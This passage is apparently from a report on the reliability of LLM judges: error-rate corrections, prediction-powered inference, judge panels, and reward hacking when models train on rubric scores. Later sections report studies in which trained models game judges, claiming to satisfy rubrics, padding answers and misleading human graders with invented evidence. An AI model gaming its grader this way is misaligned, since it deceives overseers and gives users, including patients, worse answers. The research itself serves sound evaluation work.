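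The correction also magnifies sampling error. As the base rate goes from 0% to 100%, the example judge's pass rate rises only from 38% to 95%, so each point of pass rate corresponds to 1 / 0.57, or about 1.75, points of base rate. If the 1,000 hard solutions are a random sample, the 43.7% pass rate has a margin of error of 3.1 points, and the corrected base rate of 10% has a margin of error of 5.4 points.

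That assumes the developer knows the error rates exactly. If experts estimate them by checking 200 random solutions, about 180 of which are wrong, the margin of error grows to roughly 12 points. Having the judge grade more solutions hardly helps, since most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the false pass rate. Without the judge, the developer could use the same 200 expert verdicts to estimate the base rate to within about 4 points.

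Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than the experts alone. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong work has to be right more than 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, it is more precise only for base rates between about 17% and 83%. The judge in the example is not more precise at any base rate. The researchers also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers. None was more precise than the experts alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 Mini was more precise on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

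### Why the error rates don't carry over

The correction would take much less work if developers could measure the error rates once and reuse them. But the formula is only valid if those rates stay the same, though the base rate can change. Suppose a developer measures a false pass rate of 20% on an older agent's easy solutions, which experts can check quickly. On the hard tasks, where the rate is actually 38%, the formula then gives (43.7 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 31.6%, more than three times the true figure.

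Changes of this size are realistic. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B passed 32% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips, whereas a strong model that misses a case early tends to build a consistent solution around the mistake. These models are old, but newer agents also make fewer obvious mistakes, so the problem probably remains.

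Harder problems, by contrast, lowered the judges' true pass rate but did not consistently change the false pass rate. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct solutions when their own were wrong. This happened in 39% of the false fails on hard problems. In practice both rates are likely to change, because developers test their strongest agents on hard tasks.

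*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that the false pass rate has to be measured on the tested agent's own errors. Planted errors, or errors from another model, may be much easier to catch. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on LLM judges, reports that general-purpose models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, compared with 8 for the best systems.

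### How the worse agent can win

A leaderboard can put two agents in the wrong order because the judge's false pass rate varies between agents. Suppose agent A is right 30% of the time and agent B is right 20% of the time. The judge passes 95% of the correct work by either agent. B's mistakes are harder to spot, so the judge passes 45% of them but only 20% of A's. B therefore scores 55% and A scores 42.5%, even though A is right more often.

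| | Correct | Correct work passed | Wrong work passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30% | 28.5% | 14% | 42.5% |
| Agent B | 20% | 19% | 36% | 55% |

On easier tasks, the same judge could rank A and B correctly. If A were right 90% of the time and B 80%, A would score 87.5% and B 85%.

Correcting each score with that agent's own error rates recovers the true success rates, 30% for A and 20% for B. Using the average false pass rate, 32.5%, for both agents gives A 16% and B 36%, which is still the wrong order. A shared rate can never change the order, because the formula subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number. The correction only widens the gap, here from 12.5 to 20 points.

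*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same thing with real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge passed Gemma's right answers only 9 points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave an interval too wide to be useful. Another method, which used separate expert labels for each model, got the order right but overstated the gap at 15 points.

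Fiedler recommends that anyone who publishes judge scores also report the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when those rates are high or differ between models.

When two models are both more accurate than the judge, the judge can score the better one lower. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a judge that uses its own answers as the key. Suppose it gets 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Two models also get those 84 right, plus four more for the first model and ten more for the second. On the questions they miss, they give the same wrong answers as the judge. The first model is right 88 times and matches the key 96 times, while the second is right 94 times but matches the key only 90 times, because the judge marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

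A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time can still rank models wrongly. It could overrate one model by ten points and underrate another by ten, so without further information it can only rank models that differ by more than 20 points.

### Prediction-powered inference

The method that got the order right in Fiedler's test is a form of prediction-powered inference. The judge grades all the work, and experts grade a random sample of it. The developer calculates how far the judge's average is from the experts' on that sample, then adjusts the judge's overall score by that amount.

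Suppose experts check 200 of the hard solutions and find 20 correct, while the judge passed 87 of them. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 43.5% and the experts' is 10%, so the judge's rate is 33.5 points too high. Subtracting this from the overall 43.7% gives an estimate of 10.2%. The method doesn't need separate estimates of the two error rates, but it does need new expert labels for each agent and set of tasks.

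A noisy judge can make the basic version less precise than the experts alone. The usual remedy is to give the judge less weight when its verdicts track the experts' poorly. These are the approximate margins of error for the judge in the example, with 200 expert labels and a very large number of judged solutions:

| Method | Hard tasks (10% correct) | Easy tasks (90% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
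| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±6.7 points | ±4.0 points |
| Weighted version | ±3.9 points | ±3.5 points |

The weighted version matches the precision of experts alone with 12% fewer expert labels on the hard tasks and 31% fewer on the easy ones. The share of labels saved equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4, and the judge in the example is below that on both sets, at 0.12 and 0.31. In the paper's simulations, adding a judge at 0.4 gave the same precision as having about 1.5 times as many expert labels.

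### A limit on how much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives.

Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 answers and the judge agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100. The saving depends on which ten verdicts the judge gets wrong:

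| The judge's ten mistakes | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|
| It fails ten correct answers and catches all ten wrong ones | 44% |
| It fails five correct answers and passes five wrong ones | 20% |
| It passes all ten wrong answers | none |

In the best case, the judge rejects 20 answers and half of the rejections are false alarms, so experts still have to find out what share of the rejected answers are wrong. As the model and the judge both get closer to perfect, the best possible saving approaches 50%. The last row shows a judge that passes everything.

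The proof assumes that:

- every verdict is a pass or a fail;
- experts check a random sample of the work;
- the method uses only the verdicts, not the content of the tasks;
- the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

The last assumption is the most likely to fail. On the hard tasks in the example, the judge agrees with the experts 65% of the time and the agent is right only 10% of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply. The judge still saves only 12% of the labels, because it passes so many wrong solutions. QEDBench has a borderline case, in which experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs. If GPT-5.2 Pro judged those proofs with its average error rates, it would agree with the experts on about 87% of them, slightly too often for the theorem to apply, and would save about a quarter of the labels.

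Dorner and colleagues found much the same in tests on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench. The savings stayed below half even for some models weaker than the judge. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than the leading models judging it. The models are old, but the proof does not depend on which models are used.

Larger savings are possible if checking the work is much easier than doing it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to 75%. Checking may be much easier for a judge that can run the code or recalculate the spreadsheet, but it probably isn't for one that has to solve a research problem to grade it.

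### What voting can and cannot fix

Developers often ask several judges and take the majority verdict. If three judges each pass 38% of wrong solutions and make their errors independently, a wrong solution passes when all three accept it or exactly two do:

0.38³ + 3 × 0.38² × 0.62 = 5.5% + 26.9% = 32.3%

Using three judges therefore triples the cost but removes less than a sixth of the false passes. Nine independent judges would bring the false pass rate down to about 23%. Majority voting raises the rate if independent judges each pass more than half of the wrong work. For example, three independent judges with Llama 4 Maverick's 74.8% false pass rate on QEDBench would pass 84% of the flawed proofs by majority vote. If the judges all make the same errors, voting doesn't change the rate.

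Real judges fall in between, because they share some of their mistakes. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth: n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of chatbot answers, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine older judges, which makes them worth 2.2. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the number above 2.6.

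Kohli's judges had to decide how two sentences were logically related, and the answer that most of 100 people chose counted as correct. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. Even so, when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Suppose the three judges in the example have a correlation of 0.56 because they always give the same verdict on 56% of solutions and vote independently on the rest. The majority's false pass rate is then about 35.5%, barely lower than a single judge's 38%.

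Requiring all three judges to pass a solution works better than a majority vote. On the hard tasks, 63% of the solutions that pass would be right if the judges were independent, compared with 22% for a single judge. With the correlation above, that falls to 30%.

### What a few expert checks add

Experts can estimate what share of passing solutions are right by checking a random sample of them. Suppose they check 50 of the 437 passes on the hard tasks and find 11 right. That is 22%, with a margin of error of about 11 points, which is rough but enough to show that most of the passes are wrong. If each check takes an hour, one person could do this in little more than a week.

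Measuring the judge's false pass rate takes more checks because only wrong solutions count toward it. If experts find 100 wrong solutions and the judge passed 38 of them, the estimated rate is 38%, with a margin of error of about 9.5 points. To find 100 wrong solutions, experts would have to check about 111 randomly chosen solutions on the hard tasks and about 1,000 on the easy ones.

A developer can't do this once and then rely on the judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves a version of this for rankings based on human preferences. If people gradually stop comparing two models, the estimate of how often they prefer one to the other cannot keep improving at the normal rate, even if the judge stays the same.

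Experts can learn more from the same number of checks by choosing which work to check. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* recommends spending more expert time where the judge's ratings predict the experts' ratings poorly. On the hard tasks, this is the work the judge passes. Suppose experts check 150 random passes and 50 random rejections from a large batch with the same rates, and find that 22% of the passes and about 1% of the rejections are correct. Passes make up 43.7% of the batch and rejections 56.3%, so the estimated share of correct work is 0.437 × 22% + 0.563 × 1%, or about 10%.

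The margin is about 3.2 points, compared with 4.2 for 200 random checks. Random checks alone would need a sample of about 330 to match it. Dorner's limit does not cover this design, because the experts no longer check a uniformly random sample. The design is weakest on rejections, because the experts check only 50 of them. Even if none of those 50 is correct, as many as 6% of all rejections could be, which would raise the true figure by more than three points.

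## What happens when models are trained on the score

The corrections in the last section assume that an agent stays the same while experts measure the judge's mistakes. But developers also train models on judges' scores, and the models' answers then change in response to those mistakes. If a judge gives credit for something easy to produce, training makes the model do more of it. The score rises while the work stays the same or gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

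### How a small error grows

Reinforcement learning on a score repeats the same loop hundreds of times:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 8 or 16.
2. A judge scores each answer, for example against a rubric.
3. Software compares each score with the group's average. In GRPO, a common method, it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how far apart the scores are.
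4. The software adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose three of four answers deserve 50% and the fourth deserves 40%, but the judge wrongly gives the fourth credit for a criterion worth 20 points. The fourth answer then scores 60% and is the only one above the average, so training reinforces the worst answer. Because GRPO divides each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation, the adjustment is as strong as if that answer had scored far above the others.

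The next example, also with invented numbers, shows what many such steps can do. The judge passes 95% of right answers, 95% of wrong answers that sound convincing and 10% of other wrong answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30% | 35% |
| Convincing wrong answers | 5% | 50% |
| Other wrong answers | 65% | 15% |
| Score from the judge | 40% | 82% |
| False pass rate | 16% | 75% |

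The judge's false pass rate rises because the model now makes mostly the kind of mistake that the judge misses, even though the judge is no more lenient than before.

Some shortcuts are crude. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes trained models whose answers simply claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, which could earn high scores. When Qwen3-32B regraded the answers that made such claims, their score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Late in one run, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of the questions, so the rubric could no longer separate better answers from worse ones on those questions.

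### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how much of a model's progress came from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric.

The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

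Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

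Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all the medical criteria, which many developers might tolerate. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved. These estimates are cautious, because a credit counted as deserved if even one panel member agreed with it.

Training with the weak judge helped at first. The model's score on HealthBench, which a different judge graded, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Training with the strong judge brought the HealthBench score to 31.6%. The score the weak judge gave kept rising until the end of the run, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

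Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software calculates how likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop training.

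### The mistakes that training exploited

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. Language models then sorted the cases, most of which fell into three groups of similar size:

- The answer met only part of the criterion (36%). For example, a criterion required an explanation of at least three items, and the judge accepted an answer that mentioned several relevant examples.
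- The judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out (35%). In one case, the answer made a recommendation without the required explanation of why it was necessary.
- The answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim (29%). One rubric requires the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge making this kind of mistake might accept an answer that says only that pregnancy affects the blood.

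The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share for both. Peng and colleagues had also found that judges accepted partial evidence when grading agents' work, so a better judge probably still makes this mistake, but less often.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Better marking did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model that they had trained with the strong judge and had the three panel models compare its answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. These are the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

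| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more of the "contains" criteria had more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was no higher. Factual correctness was rated by the number of errors, so a longer answer could get a lower rating even if its error rate was the same, though a patient reading it would still see more false statements.

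Training with the strong judge did less harm. In science, the overall rating fell by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65 with the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once, and their panel consists of language models, which may share a bias against long answers.

### Cheap points in medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) reports a larger decline and explains it differently. Its main experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with the usual weighted sum of criteria as the score. Rubric coverage, the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is measured on other HealthBench criteria, which physicians wrote and which were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

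One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question. One criterion requires that the advice to seek emergency care not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not clinicians, scored both measures. On a separate set of answers labeled by physicians, it agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65 on a version of F1). But the size of the decline depends heavily on the judge. When a model from the same family as the training judge did the scoring, appropriateness fell by 8 points instead of 28.

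The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the training score changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless, high-risk test did not lower it. Any developer could run a similar check before paying for a training run.

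### Regrouping the same criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing a decisive criterion by meeting easy ones. To test this, the researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it.

Suppose a group has three criteria: "advises urgent care", worth 10 points, and "names the warning signs" and "suggests fluids", worth 5 each. Under a weighted sum, an answer that suggests fluids always earns 5 points for doing so. If the group is all-or-nothing, the answer earns 20 points if it meets all three criteria and nothing otherwise.

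The researchers' own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. They compared these methods with several other changes:

| How the model was trained | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
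| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |

Regrouping the criteria without rewording them reversed about a third of the decline. Length alone does not explain the decline, because a stricter length limit shortened answers by 42% but barely improved their appropriateness. Changing the weights did not help either. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored most of the appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. A judge from another company ranked the methods in nearly the same order.

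The training data does not seem to be at fault either. The researchers also trained the model to imitate good answers from the same collection, without reinforcement learning. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness, far above ProRubric, with about the same coverage. But imitation lowered the larger 8B version's score on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, by 12 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to missing criteria, while the later paper attributes it to how the scores are added up. The later paper's results partly support both. The "added criterion" in the table is that the response should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Adding it helped about as much as regrouping, and adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness further, to 43.1. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it closely resembles what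 the physicians' criteria measure. The result for one overall mark could fit either explanation, since a judge giving such a mark may also penalise faults that no criterion mentions.

None of these rubric-based rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. Credit still adds up across groups, so a model can still raise its score by writing more. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

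The effect also depends on the subject. Training with the weighted sum lowered scores on a different set of appropriateness criteria by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria mattered there as well as their grouping.

### Making the score harder to exploit

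Another remedy is to keep changing which criteria count. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. A model may satisfy "well-organized" on any question by starting every answer with a tidy summary, but the summary adds nothing to the score when that criterion is left out. All the answers in a group are still scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

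In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. When GPT-4o-mini judged with all the criteria, its score for the medical answers rose to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Leaving out about half the criteria during training raised Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine, and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

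Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. Peak scores were similar with and without it, and in science the score fell 16 points after its peak with dropout and 22 without. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout, but finding the peak requires a stronger judge or another reliable signal. Leaving out 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none.

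*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) focuses on judges giving credit for content missing from the response. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

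To measure how often judges give credit for missing content, researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general remarks instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, so removing the required content lowered them by only 11.1 and 25.2 percentage points more.

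MetaRubric has the judge give three marks for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest mark counts. Between training stages, a model also rewrites vague criteria. For example, it could change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

Fan and Yoon tested MetaRubric on PubMedQA, whose questions about medical research have known answers, so the result does not depend on a judge's opinion. MetaRubric improved accuracy over ordinary GRPO by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points for three small models. But the best of the other training algorithms they tried came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of MetaRubric, so switching from GRPO to another algorithm could have produced most of that gain. They ran each set-up only once.

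Developers can also look for loopholes in a rubric before training on it. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that gets full marks, then another repairs the rubric. If a rubric asks only for the capital of France, for instance, an answer can name Paris, place it in Asia and still get full marks. Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

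### From small models to frontier training

These rubric experiments trained small models, mostly between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. They show that reward hacking can happen with ordinary rubrics and training methods, and they let researchers change one part of the score at a time. The problem also appeared in the larger models. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of undeserved new credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

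These experiments cannot show how large the effect is in frontier models, where it could be smaller or larger. A stronger model can meet more of the difficult criteria properly, so it has less to gain from shortcuts. But its mistakes may be harder to notice, as Zhou and colleagues found with maths solutions.

Frontier developers probably also use better training judges than GPT-4o-mini, so the strong-judge results are more relevant. However, Mahmoud and colleagues could detect the training judge's mistakes because they had a panel of stronger models. A company training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to check it with. The experiments also mainly involve written answers to single questions, so they provide little direct evidence about agents that work with files and tools for hours.

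### When people give the score

Models can learn to exploit human graders too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the predicted scores.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on the score makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained two 7B models, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. The programming task had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they used two simple tests instead. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

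After training, people approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs, but the share that was correct barely changed. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false pass rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one of the two reward models. For programs, the false pass rate rose by 18.3 points. The trained model often defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and its programs were harder to read.

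Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text.

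Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories instead of shortened ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but there was still no reward hacking. The shortened stories alone therefore don't explain the original reward hacking.

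They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. In the programming experiment, the code had also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They still accept that training on human approval can give models an incentive to mislead people, but think the original experiment greatly overstated the effect.
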